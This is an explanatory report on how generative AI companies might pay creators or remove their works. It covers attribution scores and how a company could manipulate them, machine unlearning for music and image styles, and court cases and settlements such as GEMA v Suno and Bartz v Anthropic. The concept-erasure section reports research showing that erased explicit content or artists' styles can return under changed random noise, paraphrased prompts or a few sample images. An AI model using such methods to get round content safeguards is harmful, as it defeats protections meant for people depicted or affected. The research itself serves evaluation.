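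EKFAC and D-TRAK ranked artists about equally well, but typical EKFAC scores were more than a thousand times larger than typical D-TRAK scores. Under a contract that set a price per point, payments would differ vastly depending on which method the contract named. Rescaling the scores would help, but finding the right scale for each artist requires retraining models, which attribution is supposed to make unnecessary.

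A second test used 100 artists and a model that generates musical notes instead of audio. LoGra did clearly better than TRAK, but again no artist reached the threshold, and signal-to-noise ratios were about a tenth of what royalties would require.

These experiments were small and measured only what the models learned in the additional round of training. Attribution would probably work less well for our songwriter in a commercial model. In the audio test, the true contribution of larger catalogues varied more from output to output, which gives an attribution method more to detect. Even the smallest catalogue in that test had ten tracks out of 475, while the ballad would be one song among millions.

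Noise is a reason to pay fixed fees, but fixed fees don't have to be equal. In the model, each creator's fee depends on what she could earn without the licence, so a star gets more than a beginner. Equal division is cheaper to run and nobody can dispute its arithmetic, but it may drive away the creators with the best alternatives. Zhang and colleagues argue that these will often be the most distinctive creators, whose loss would hurt the company most. A society could set a few broad fee categories based on something easy to verify, such as radio play, though that would favour songs that are already famous.

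### When the company that pays also trains the model

An AI company benefits when the works it has to pay for get low attribution scores. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested whether a company could lower those scores without breaking any rules. They gave an independent auditor the real training data, the real model and full control of the attribution method. The company could not see the method or learn its results, and could only continue training its model.

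The researchers trained a very small text model, with about 11 million weights, on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg. In each version of the experiment, they treated five books as free and the other 15 as works whose authors had to be paid. For each point checked in the model's output, the auditor found the 1,000 training passages with the highest scores and divided a dollar equally among them. Before any manipulation, the 15 payable authors together received 72 cents of each dollar.

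The researchers then trained the model further on the payable books. The authors' share fell to $0.65 under TRAK, though one would expect it to rise. As a model gets better at predicting a passage, the passage's gradient shrinks, and its score tends to shrink too. In the stronger versions of the attack, the researchers also made the model partly unlearn the five free books, which enlarged those books' gradients and shifted money to them.

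| Change to the model | Correct predictions of payable authors' text | Outputs a judge matched to the right book | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 67.4% | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Further training on payable books | 60.5% | 82.4% | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| The same, with mild unlearning of free books | 58.0% | 79.2% | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| The same, with stronger unlearning of free books | 48.4% | 82.1% | $0.26 | $0.60 |

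The model continued to imitate the authors. A language model judged which of the 20 books each output sounded like, and it was right more often after every version of the attack. For the worst-affected author, the strongest version cut the payment under TRAK from $0.13 to $0.01. In a separate demonstration, a model trained on the scripts of *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet* still wrote about Luke and the Death Star, but George Lucas's share fell from $0.45 to $0.10 and Shakespeare's rose by the same amount.

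Keating and colleagues describe their attacks as ordinary steps that a company could take for other reasons. That is fair for the further training, which had a modest effect, but less convincing for the fall to $0.26, which required deliberately making the model unlearn free books and left it much worse at predicting text. A company is unlikely to ruin a commercial model to save on royalties. The milder version is more worrying, since it cut the authors' share by about a third under TRAK with a smaller loss of accuracy. LoGra was harder to manipulate, but nobody yet knows how any of this works on a large model.

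Equal division among the 20 books would have given the payable authors $0.75 of each dollar before and after every attack. But the company could exploit this method too, by adding 20 more free books to the dataset, which would reduce the authors' share to 15/40, or $0.375.

A collecting society could close both loopholes by charging the company a fixed percentage of revenue and dividing all the money among the works it represents. The company's bill would then not depend on which works get credit, so shifting credit to Shakespeare would save it nothing. Further training could still distort how the money is split among authors, but the company would have no obvious reason to do that.

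### Recording what the user supplied

Logging what goes into the generator avoids having to estimate influence. Kim and colleagues, most of whom work for the South Korean company Neutune, tested this approach on the company's own system, MixAudio. Users give MixAudio a short recording for each instrument part and can add an existing mix that the new parts should fit, but they can't enter text prompts. For every section of a song, the system logs which recordings the user supplied, so a payment system can look up the recordings' owners, much as a collecting society does with a radio log.

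A log of inputs shows that a recording was used, but the recording may not have affected the output. To test this, the researchers replaced one input at a time and generated the part again. When they replaced the short recording, the new part's similarity in timbre to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, on a scale where unrelated clips score about 0.66 and a part and its own input about 0.92. When they replaced the mix, the harmony followed the new mix and the timbre hardly changed. Both inputs therefore shaped the output, but in different ways. On this basis, the company's system credits the short recording's owner for the performance and the mix's owner for the composition.

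The record can still miss a song that the model memorized in training and reproduces without being given it. The researchers searched the training set for matches to 994 generated parts, and three of them listened to the 171 parts that at least one search method had flagged. They confirmed 32 reproductions. In 31 cases, the match was a second copy of the recording that the user had supplied, and both copies had the same owner, so the record already named the right person. In the remaining case, the model reproduced a recording whose owner the record did not name. It did so in all eight attempts with the same inputs and in none of eight without the mix.

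One unnamed reproduction is a good result, but the true number could be higher because the listeners heard only the flagged parts and the audit left out bass and drums. The system also never generates vocals. Lyrics are a strong trigger for memorized songs, so a generator that sings would need its own audit. The search method mattered too. Neutune's own method, which compares compositions, found 29 of the 32 reproductions, while a widely used general-purpose audio encoder found one.

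Input records are the most dependable of these methods for dividing the money from outputs. They fit generators in which users start from existing recordings, as Songfox's customers do when they make covers. But most people use music generators by typing a description, so the input record contains no song. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could use the description to find a suitable licensed recording and give it to the generator. This would work, but the recording's owner would be paid whether or not the model had learned anything from it.

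The record also leaves out musicians whose work was used only to train the generator. If the model was trained on the ballad but no user ever selects it, our songwriter earns nothing from the outputs. If a separate payment for training were divided equally, she would at least receive a share, and no one would have to work out what the model had learned from her song.

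## Can a trained model be made to forget a work or a style?

A songwriter may want an AI company to remove her ballad from its model instead of paying her an equal share of the training money. The company could train a new model without the ballad, adjust the existing model's weights, or block certain outputs. Only retraining is sure to remove the ballad, but it costs far more than the other methods. None of these methods reliably removes an illustrator's style.

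### Retraining without the ballad

The company gets the surest result by deleting the ballad from its training data and training a new model from scratch, so the deleted files have no effect on the new weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often call this the "gold standard" and measure cheaper methods against it.

*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) estimates that retraining the image model Stable Diffusion v2 would take about 150,000 hours on one graphics chip. At $2 an hour, that comes to $300,000, which no company is likely to spend to remove one ballad. If the company collected 1,000 requests and retrained once, each would cost $300. Leaving the ballad out of a new version the company already planned to train would cost very little, but the songwriter would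 have to wait for that version.

The company also has to find every copy. The dataset may contain the ballad as an album track, a live recording, several covers and dozens of lyric pages. Developers rarely organize training data by owner, so they would have to search for the copies with software that makes mistakes. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering image datasets often misses some of the targeted material, even when it discards so much else that the model's pictures get worse.

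### Retraining one shard

Retraining takes less computation if the company prepares for removal before training. It can divide the data into, say, ten parts called shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the ten models' predictions. If the ballad is in only one shard, the company retrains only that shard's model, which takes about 15,000 chip-hours instead of 150,000. This is one form of what Bogen and colleagues call structural removal, and it gives the same guarantee as full retraining.

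The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If ten songwriters ask at once and their songs are in random shards, the company will have to retrain 6.5 of the ten models on average, which saves only 35%. With fifty requests, it would probably have to retrain all ten. It could retrain fewer if it could guess which songs were most likely to be withdrawn and put them in the same shard.

Using more shards reduces the computation each request requires but leaves each model with less to learn from. With ten shards, each model trains on a tenth of the music, and a rare instrument might appear in only one or two shards. Combining the models recovers some of the lost quality, but the company then has to run ten models to make one song. The loss would depend on the data and the number of shards. Results from other kinds of AI are a poor guide, because researchers developed most of these methods for models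 that sort things into categories, where their answers can be combined by a vote.

Sharding also can't be added to a model after it has been trained. Bogen and colleagues give Llama 3 as an example of a model trained without it.

### Running the training backwards

The simplest method of machine unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training step, which changes the weights to reduce the loss (the model's prediction error):

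New weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. To make the model forget the ballad, the company changes the sign and uses only the ballad:

New weights = old weights + η × gradient of the loss on the ballad

Suppose again that a model has only two weights and the ballad's gradient is (2, 1). With a learning rate of 0.01, one step adds 0.02 to the first weight and 0.01 to the second. This raises the loss on the ballad by about 0.02 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.05, as intended. But if a lullaby by someone else has the gradient (1, 1), its loss also rises, by about 0.03, because the model uses the same weights for both songs. In a real model, the weights that help predict the ballad's chorus also help the model stay in tune, keep time and follow a verse with a chorus.

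Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. Ordinary training slows as the predictions approach the best the model can manage, but gradient ascent increases the loss, which can rise without limit. If the company continues too long, the model may lose the ability to make music at all.

In random labelling, the company pairs the ballad's description with an unrelated target and trains the model in the normal way on the false pair. This weakens the link between the description and the ballad, but it can also teach the model to ignore descriptions.

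A company can limit the damage by training on other music at the same time, or by protecting the weights that matter most for that music, as Choi and colleagues did when they used unlearning to estimate influence. How well this protection works depends on which music the company chooses.

### The No Encore experiment

*No Encore* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to apply machine unlearning to a model that generates music from text. The researchers used the small version of MusicGen, which its developers trained on 20,000 hours of licensed music, partly from the stock-music site Pond5. They chose about 500 Pond5 tracks at random for the model to forget. To check whether unlearning had damaged the model, they used MusicCaps, a separate collection of music with text descriptions.

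They ran 10,000 steps of gradient ascent on one copy of the model and 1,000 steps of random labelling on another. They stopped there because further training made the loss explode and ruined the model. They had also cut the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value to keep training stable.

The results were compared on three measures. Fréchet audio distance (FAD) measures how far the generated music as a whole is from real music, so a higher figure means it sounds less natural. KL divergence measures how much an audio classifier's labels for the generated music, such as its genre, differ from those for the real track. The CLAP score measures how well the music fits the text prompt. If unlearning worked, FAD and KL would rise and CLAP would fall for the Pond5 tracks, while all three would stay about the same for MusicCaps.

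| Music and measure | Original model | After gradient ascent | After random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond5 (to forget), FAD | 3.33 | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Pond5, KL | 1.23 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| Pond5, CLAP | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| MusicCaps (to keep), FAD | 4.91 | 9.46 | 9.93 |
| MusicCaps, KL | 1.45 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| MusicCaps, CLAP | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

FAD rose by about 16% for the music the model was supposed to forget and roughly doubled for the music it was supposed to keep, which is nearly the opposite of what a songwriter or an AI company would want. After gradient ascent, the music the model generated from the Pond5 descriptions sounded worse, but its general type was slightly closer to that of the originals. Random labelling made the music fit its descriptions less well in both collections.

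The comparison is a little unfair to the two methods, because MusicGen had never been trained on MusicCaps and performed worse on it from the start. Testing other Pond5 tracks would have shown more directly how the methods affected the model's performance on the rest of its training data. The researchers collected the 500 tracks from the Pond5 site, so some may not have been in the training data.

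None of the three measures shows whether the model can still reproduce a particular track, which is the more serious gap for a songwriter whose chorus it has memorized. The model might produce worse music in general and still generate her chorus word for word. Kim and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and conclude that existing methods don't work when applied directly to music. Better methods may well work, but the researchers point out that someone would first have to decide what the model should forget. A melody may belong to one songwriter, but she shares most of her harmony and rhythm with other songwriters.

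### Erasing a style from an image model

Researchers have made more progress with images. A model such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the prompt. To erase an illustrator's style, researchers keep one copy of the model unedited and adjust the weights of another. When a prompt contains the illustrator's name, the edited model should produce what the unedited one would for a neutral prompt such as "an illustration". Many methods also try to preserve the model's responses to a list of other prompts, according to Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) in *Unlearn in Context*. The quickest methods calculate the new weights directly and take seconds, according to Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*.

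Concept erasure typically doesn't require any of an illustrator's own pictures, because researchers can use the images the model generates when prompted with her name. This is convenient, but it also means the method changes how the model responds to her name without addressing the files the model was trained on.

*Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, November 2026) tested five erasure methods on SD-Turbo, a fast image model. The researchers ran each method in its standard form and in a version with tougher training, which concentrated on the random starting points most likely to bring the style back. They erased ten styles one at a time, including those of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, and asked the model for "a painting in the style of" each. A separate program then tried to recognize the style. The table shows some of the results.

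| Erasure method | Erased style still recognized | Other nine styles recognized |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| AGE | 31.8% | 65.4% |
| ESD | 26.1% | 58.7% |
| ACE, tougher training | 20.4% | 82.4% |
| Receler, tougher training | 6.4% | 55.2% |

Across the ten versions, the program recognized the erased style in an average of 6.4% to 31.8% of pictures. The most thorough method also damaged the other styles the most. ACE with tougher training is probably the best compromise because it left the other styles nearly intact, but one in five of its pictures still had the erased style.

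These averages combine very different results. Van Gogh's style almost disappeared under every method, with at most 6% of pictures still recognizable. Monet's style remained recognizable in 14% to 100% of pictures, depending on the method. Under AGE, the program recognized Van Gogh in 1% of pictures and Monet in all of them. The difference may be because "Impressionism" was another of the ten styles. A model that no longer responds to Monet's name may produce an ordinary Impressionist landscape instead, and the program may still classify it as a Monet. An illustrator who works in a popular tradition could have the same problem.

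Objects were much easier to erase. When Komaei Koma and colleagues used the same methods on objects such as churches and golf balls, recognition of the erased object fell from 83.2% to 0.4% or less, usually with little effect on the rest.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) suggest in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* that removing a style requires changing more of the model, because a style consists of texture, brushwork, colour and contour across the whole picture, while an object usually has a clear outline. They took models from which earlier methods had erased something and copied the edited parts into the original model one at a time. Of the 16 parts they tested, the most important accounted for 72% of the effect for a celebrity's face, 26% for an object and 21% for an artist's style.

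The damage also spread more evenly when styles were erased than when objects were. With objects, 39% of the side effects were on the eight most closely related concepts tested and 29% on the eight most distant. With styles, the shares were 35% and 33%. This difference is modest in both experiments, so it probably explains only part of the gap in the results. Still, a developer who protects only the closest styles when erasing a style will miss much of the damage.

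### What the style tests leave out

Most of these tests use prompts that name the artist. But a user can ask for a fox in loose black ink with pale grey washes, and may get something close to our illustrator's picture books without typing her name. Pham and colleagues show why erasing a name may not be enough. A model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, and they added random noise to the numbers for "a photo of church". With a noise ratio of 0.3, an unedited model still drew a recognizable church 75% of the time, compared with 86% without noise. Many different inputs can therefore produce the same concept, and an edit that targets only one of them can miss the rest.

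Erased content can also return when only the random starting noise changes. Komaei Koma and colleagues tested this with explicit images, using prompts that had seemed safe after erasure. With different noise, the erased content came back in up to 55% of pictures, depending on the method. A company that checks only one picture per prompt could easily tell an illustrator, wrongly, that her style is gone.

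Researchers have also recovered erased styles, and *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports bringing back Van Gogh's with only a few sample pictures.

Removing one artist's style from a model can harm other artists. *ForceForget* (2026) found that several methods for erasing Van Gogh also damaged the model's version of Picasso. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) measured similar damage with dog breeds in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. When existing methods erased one breed, the bluetick, recognition of other breeds fell from 100% to between 46% and 74%. With the researchers' own method, it still fell to 76%. If the same happens with illustrators' styles, removing one illustrator's style at her request could make the model worse at imitating a colleague who had licensed their own work and expected royalties.

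A commercial service would have to handle thousands of requests, often at different times. Lee and colleagues erased 12 styles one after another with two established methods. Each method worked well for the first style, but by the end the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures of anything. Each erasure began from weights that the previous ones had already changed, so the model drifted further from the original. Erasing all 12 together from the original weights did much less harm, but they had to start again with the full list whenever a new request arrived. If the work is proportional to the length of the list, handling 100 requests as they arrive takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 erasures, compared with 100 if they are handled in one yearly batch.

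*Semantic Surgery* (2025) reports a test in which researchers tried to erase 100 artists from a model at once and keep 100 others. A version of the erasure method ESD damaged the model's pictures about equally for both groups, with scores for how well they matched the prompts of 19.66 for the erased artists and 19.55 for the others.

Newer methods work much better for long sequences of erasures. Wu and colleagues erased 100 celebrities one after another from Stable Diffusion v1.4. After erasure with five of the seven existing methods they tested, a recognition program could identify almost none of the 100 other celebrities they wanted to keep. Their own method stops each edit from changing the neutral replacement and steers it away from the directions of earlier edits. It reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 88.0% to 3.5%, while recognition of the others fell only from 70.6%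 to 65.9%. This is encouraging, but faces were the easiest of the three kinds of target in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. For styles, Wu and colleagues report that their method scored 73% lower than the strongest earlier method on a measure of damage to unrelated pictures.

Stable Diffusion v1.4 and SD-Turbo are also small and old compared with the image generators most people now use. Researchers choose them because anyone can download and edit the weights. Many newer systems predict a picture piece by piece, much as a language model predicts words. *OBLIVIATE* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) found that applying a standard erasure method to such models damaged their pictures before it removed the target. The paper's own method worked on three of these models for explicit content and brand logos. An illustrator who wants her style removed from a leading commercial model still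 has little public evidence that its developer could do it.

### Blocking the output instead

An output filter avoids these side effects because it doesn't change the weights. It works best for the ballad's lyrics, since a filter for long matches rarely blocks anything else by mistake. But to find those matches, the company has to keep a copy or a fingerprint of the lyrics, so a songwriter who wants the company to delete every copy of her work may have to give up the filter.

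Style is much harder to filter, because users can describe the illustrator's pictures without naming her. A program that recognizes her style in the finished picture would catch some of those attempts, but it would also block many pictures that don't imitate her. Suppose a service generates a million pictures a day, of which 100 imitate her, and the program catches 90% of the imitations while wrongly flagging 1% of everything else. It would block 90 imitations and about 10,000 other pictures. Some of those 10,000 might be made by users who had never heard of her, or by the illustrator herself.

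Zhang and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system weakens the target style during image generation, and only when a user requests that style. A user who asked for a fox in a snowy wood in that style would still get the scene, but with different brushwork. This degrades other images less than permanently changing the weights does. But it depends on detecting that the user wants the style and, like a filter, it protects the artist only on services that run it.

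### Why a style can outlast the artist's works

Even if the company deletes every fox picture the illustrator drew and retrains the model from scratch, the new model may still imitate her. If other people have posted pictures in her style, the model can learn it from them. Without imitators, it can still learn ink lines from one group of artists, pale washes from another and foxes from wildlife photographs, and a user who knows her books can then ask for the combination. If the service accepts pictures as prompts, the user can also upload one of her covers and ask for more like it. This gives the model the missing information without changing its weights.

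CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse them. Its training data contained no unlicensed copies of Disney's Mickey Mouse drawings. But it did include people's own photographs, some apparently from Disney theme parks, and the model can still produce a recognizable Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues, a group of 37 computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers, use this example to argue that removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals.

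Removal applies to the files a model was trained on. A company can guarantee the removal of particular files, such as a scan or a recording, by retraining the model without them. It can't remove a style or a character this way, because no definite set of files contains one. Deleting too few files leaves the style in place. To be sure of removing Spider-Man, a company might have to delete comic books, images of spiders and everything in red and blue, which would make the model much less useful.

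Suppression restricts what a model outputs. It can roughly target a style, but the information may remain in the weights and appear in response to another prompt. It also tends to block too much, because no program can reliably decide which pictures are similar enough to infringe copyright or which of those are lawful parodies. Most methods that researchers call "unlearning" for generative models are suppression in this sense, because they change the model's behaviour without guaranteeing that the work has been removed from its weights.

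The argument is convincing for styles and characters but weaker for long passages of text. Once the company has deleted every copy of the ballad's lyrics and retrained, the model is extremely unlikely to write them by accident. Even if it had a 50% chance of guessing each word, the chance of getting 100 in a row right would be about one in 10^30. Removing the lyrics would therefore suppress them too. The model could more easily reproduce a short melody by accident, just as two songwriters can easily arrive at the same few notes.

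The group partly accepts the objection that suppression may be good enough in practice, since nobody demands perfection from other technologies. They note that in 2019 the EU's highest court let Google hide search results about a person in Europe without requiring it to delete the underlying data, and they expect judges to ask whether a company's efforts were reasonable. Later research has made suppression more precise, but the suppressed material still isn't removed from the model. Zhang and colleagues, for example, gave up trying to delete styles from the weights because styles are so spread out within the model.

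Whether suppression is good enough also depends on the complaint. If the illustrator objects because customers get imitations of her books for almost nothing, a filter that stops most of them would help her, even if the weights never change. But even a perfect filter would not address the songwriter's complaint if she objects because the company used her ballad without asking. Retraining without the ballad would at least end that use, even if the new model could still write a song like hers.

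## Have courts and settlements given creators payment, removal or both?

Creators have had more success in getting money from AI companies than in getting their works removed from models. The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* paid authors for pirated books but left every model unchanged. A court in Munich went further in July 2026, when it ordered the music generator Suno to stop storing six songs in its weights unless it gets a licence.

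### Six songs and 338 prompts

The German society GEMA sued Suno, an American company, in January 2025. Suno had trained its models on millions of recordings and did not dispute that the six songs in the case were among them. It had copied them from YouTube by bypassing the "rolling cipher", a measure that hides and keeps changing the address of each audio file.

GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted Suno with each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "Schlager" (German pop), but gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), they entered the same prompt 4 times for the refrain of "Mambo No. 5", 8 times for "Rasputin", 12 for "Forever Young", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 124 for "Big in Japan" and 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht". Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so 176 prompts would have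 produced about 352. For each song, GEMA gave the court the one recording that most clearly resembled the original.

Suno argued that anyone who enters complete lyrics has already narrowed down the music, and that its weights are too small to store even 1% of the training data. The court rejected both arguments. Lyrics affect which syllables a singer stresses, but they don't determine the melody, and the same words can fit a slow ballad or a fast dance song. The size of the weights was irrelevant because GEMA claimed only that the model had memorized these six songs. The court also ruled out coincidence because the matching passages were long and complex.

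GEMA picked the best matches from many recordings, which made Suno look more prone to copying than a typical output would. But that selection doesn't explain where the melodies came from. Even if each recording had a one-in-a-million chance of matching a song by accident, the chance of any match in 352 recordings would be only about one in 2,800. Suno itself told the court that its model learns a stronger link between a song's lyrics and its music when the training data contains several versions of the song, which is a fair description of how memorization happens.

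The court refused Suno's request for an expert opinion on whether the songs were in the model, which leaves its finding on that question more open to challenge than it needed to be. In *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, Morrison Foerster expects the court's treatment of the prompts as "simple and open-ended" to be a main issue on appeal.

### Why a filter would not be enough

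Under German law, a copy is any physical form of a work that lets people perceive the work, directly or with a device. The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which also discards detail and needs a player. It added that a copy exists even if only someone with full access to the weights could extract the song.

Suno said it had installed filters to suppress copyrighted lyrics. Under the court's reasoning, a filter could prevent infringing outputs but would leave the infringing copy in the weights. Suno would therefore need to remove the songs from the weights to keep using the model in Germany without a licence.

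Suno also relied on the exception for text and data mining. The court held that the exception can cover copies made to prepare training data, but not copies of songs that remain in the model afterwards, because these serve no further analysis. Suno had no lawful access to the recordings anyway, because it had circumvented YouTube's protection.

The court then went further than it had to, reasoning that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on copyrighted works. If higher courts agree, a developer that can't control what its model memorizes may need licences for all the protected works it trains on, including those whose owners never opted out.

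### What Suno has to do

The court ordered that, without GEMA's consent, Suno may not copy the six songs in the United States to train a music model, store them in a model in Germany, offer such a model or a service based on it to the public in Germany, or reproduce and publicly perform altered versions like the ones GEMA had generated. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

GEMA lost on one point, its claim that Suno had infringed the "making available" right, which applies when people can get a work at a time they choose. The court reasoned that users can't choose when they get a song if they may need 176 attempts. GEMA said it had obtained other infringing versions of the songs but had not submitted them. Losing this point made little practical difference, because the court found that Suno had infringed a broader right to communicate the songs to the public.

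Suno must disclose its income from four of the songs and owes damages for them, in an amount not yet decided. So far, the only specific sum it must pay GEMA is €5,049.70 for pre-lawsuit legal fees, plus interest. GEMA did not seek damages for "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". One of the three writers of those songs had not signed an agreement supporting the case, but the consent of the other two was enough to get the ban.

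The order about American training is unusual. German law lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court, and the Munich judges read this to cover infringements abroad. They applied American law and rejected Suno's fair use defence, mainly because its outputs were substantially similar to the originals and could replace them. One of their arguments is weak. They reasoned that with 2.2 million visitors a month, Suno could harm the market for the songs even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close match. But that rate came from prompts containing a famous song's complete lyrics, and the court did not know how many users enter those. It had evidence that some do, including YouTube tutorials on making covers with Suno.

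German authorities can't enforce the ban in the United States without its consent. Within Germany, GEMA can enforce the four prohibitions during an appeal if it provides security of €150,000 for each (€600,000 in total) to cover Suno's losses should the judgment be overturned.

Suno disagreed with the judgment and was considering an appeal, according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026). On 19 August, Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described an appeal as possible, and the law firm CMS lists the judgment as not final.

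The court did not order Suno to delete its weights, retrain or use machine unlearning. Suno could try to comply by replacing the model, removing the songs from it or blocking German users. Moving the weights to servers outside Germany would probably not be enough, because the ban on offering the service in Germany would still apply. Suno told the court in April 2026 that it no longer kept any weights on German servers. The court disregarded this statement because it came too late. It said that only a binding promise backed by a penalty would have removed the need for a ban.

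### The ban as leverage

GEMA says that it does not want to stop AI companies from using its repertoire in general, and that its lawsuits are meant to obtain licence fees. Its conduct towards Suno fits this aim. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* says Suno ignored repeated requests to license the songs before the lawsuit. German copyright law allows owners to demand the destruction of unlawful copies, but GEMA did not demand this in its claims against Suno. Every ban it asked for applies only to use without its consent.

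The court accepted this use of an injunction. It noted that Suno could avoid the injunction by taking a licence, and that GEMA's willingness to grant one did not make its request for an injunction unreasonable. By 19 August, Suno had announced a licensing deal with the German music company BMG. The deal is weak evidence that the injunction worked, because it was not with GEMA, and Suno and BMG may have been negotiating for months.

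A ban gives rightsholders more leverage when removing their works is expensive. Suppose Suno would have to spend €3 million to retrain a model without the six songs, while an ordinary AI licence for them would cost €50,000. If the German market is worth more than €3 million to Suno, it would pay up to €3 million to keep the model as it is. If engineers found a reliable way to make the model unlearn the songs for €20,000, Suno would have no reason to pay GEMA more than that. Expensive removal therefore helps songwriters who want money and hurts those who want their songs out of the model.

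This leverage applies mainly to models that already exist. Suno can leave six songs out of its next model with little loss, so GEMA's bargaining power over that model depends on how much Suno wants the rest of the repertoire. It probably wants much of it, since it has told an American court that it trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet.

A songwriter who wants her song out of Suno's model can't count on a case like this, because GEMA, not the songwriter, can lift the ban. GEMA says its members have already given it the rights for generative AI, partly through a clause covering types of use that were unknown when they signed. But to avoid legal uncertainty, it asked the writers in this case to sign extra agreements giving it exclusive rights over AI uses of the songs, so it may not consider the older contracts entirely safe. If GEMA later licenses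 the songs to Suno, the writers will get a share of the fees and the songs can stay in the model's weights.

### Do weights contain copies?

The same Munich court had already ruled for GEMA against OpenAI in November 2025. That case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs (Thyagarajan, *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*). GEMA had shown that very simple prompts could get ChatGPT to produce complete lyrics, such as those of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" (SUISA, *Munich AI ruling in summary*, 2025). The court found that the model had memorized the lyrics and that OpenAI, rather than its users, was responsible for the outputs. It prohibited further use without a licence and held OpenAI liable for damages. OpenAI has appealed.

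The evidence was simpler than in the Suno case because anyone can compare two texts line by line. GEMA's prompts to Suno already contained the lyrics, so only the music could show that the model had memorized anything. The court had to decide whether listeners would recognize the compositions even though the recordings differed from the originals. If the Suno judgment stands, a songwriter can base a claim on a model's memorization of her melody as well as her lyrics.

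An English judge seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also decided in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over the use of its pictures to train the image model Stable Diffusion. It dropped its main copyright claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). It then argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. According to CMS, the judge accepted that a model could in principle count as an "article" under the relevant law, but held that Stable Diffusion contained no infringing copies.

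The courts differ less than they appear to, because the claimants brought different arguments and evidence. GEMA presented six recognizable songs as evidence of memorization. Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. It argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights in Britain would have infringed its copyright. A British songwriter who could make a model reproduce her song would have a stronger case than Getty did.

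Getty won a narrow trade mark claim over old versions of the model that had reproduced its watermarks. The Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 10 November 2026 on whether an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work. If Getty wins, British creators may be able to object to imported models without proving memorization.

The EU's highest court may settle the question for Germany and the other member states. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains about the training and outputs of Google's Gemini, and Bristows expects the court to address memorization and the text and data mining exception (*GEMA v Suno*). The case was still pending in August 2026, with a non-binding opinion from the court's Advocate General due on 3 September. The Munich judges considered the existing case law clear enough to rule without referring questions to the EU court, so a different answer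 in *Like Company* could undermine both of GEMA's victories.

### Payment for pirated books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over millions of books that Anthropic had downloaded from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In a September 2025 settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees. Many authors would have to share their payment with their publishers.

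Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two libraries and the copies it had made from them, except for anything it was legally required to keep. The agreement did not require Anthropic to retrain, change or withdraw any model. It gave the company no licence for future training, and authors kept the right to sue over outputs that copy their books.

The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, so the authors' bargaining power came from Anthropic's acquisition of pirated copies. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which for 482,000 books is between about $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to settle.

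Anthropic's settlement with authors covered only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time, so many authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded received nothing. It also offers little to a songwriter whose ballad a company acquired lawfully, because the authors' strongest claim was about how Anthropic obtained their books and would not apply to her.

### Licences that replace the old model

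Two music industry settlements promised something closer to removal. Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Suno a month later. Both deals included licences, and the companies did not disclose the payments.

Warner and Suno announced that Suno would introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones when the new ones were ready. They also planned to limit downloads of user-generated songs. Universal and Udio announced that a new service, trained on licensed music, would launch in 2026. Until then, Udio would keep its existing service running without downloads and with filters and fingerprinting.

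These deals went further than *Bartz* because the labels negotiated over what would happen to the product as well as money. Warner did not have to prove that Suno's model had memorized any particular song. A company that is about to get permission to train on a large catalogue also has a reason to build a new model, so it gives up less by retiring the old one than it would after losing a lawsuit.

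But in its judgment of 31 July 2026, eight months after the Warner deal, Munich Regional Court I found that Suno had not deactivated its older models, versions 3.5 and 4. Replacing a model also doesn't necessarily remove a songwriter's work, because the new model may train on the same song under her label's licence. Musicians have since sued Warner and Universal over whether the people who played on the recordings were paid or told about the deals.

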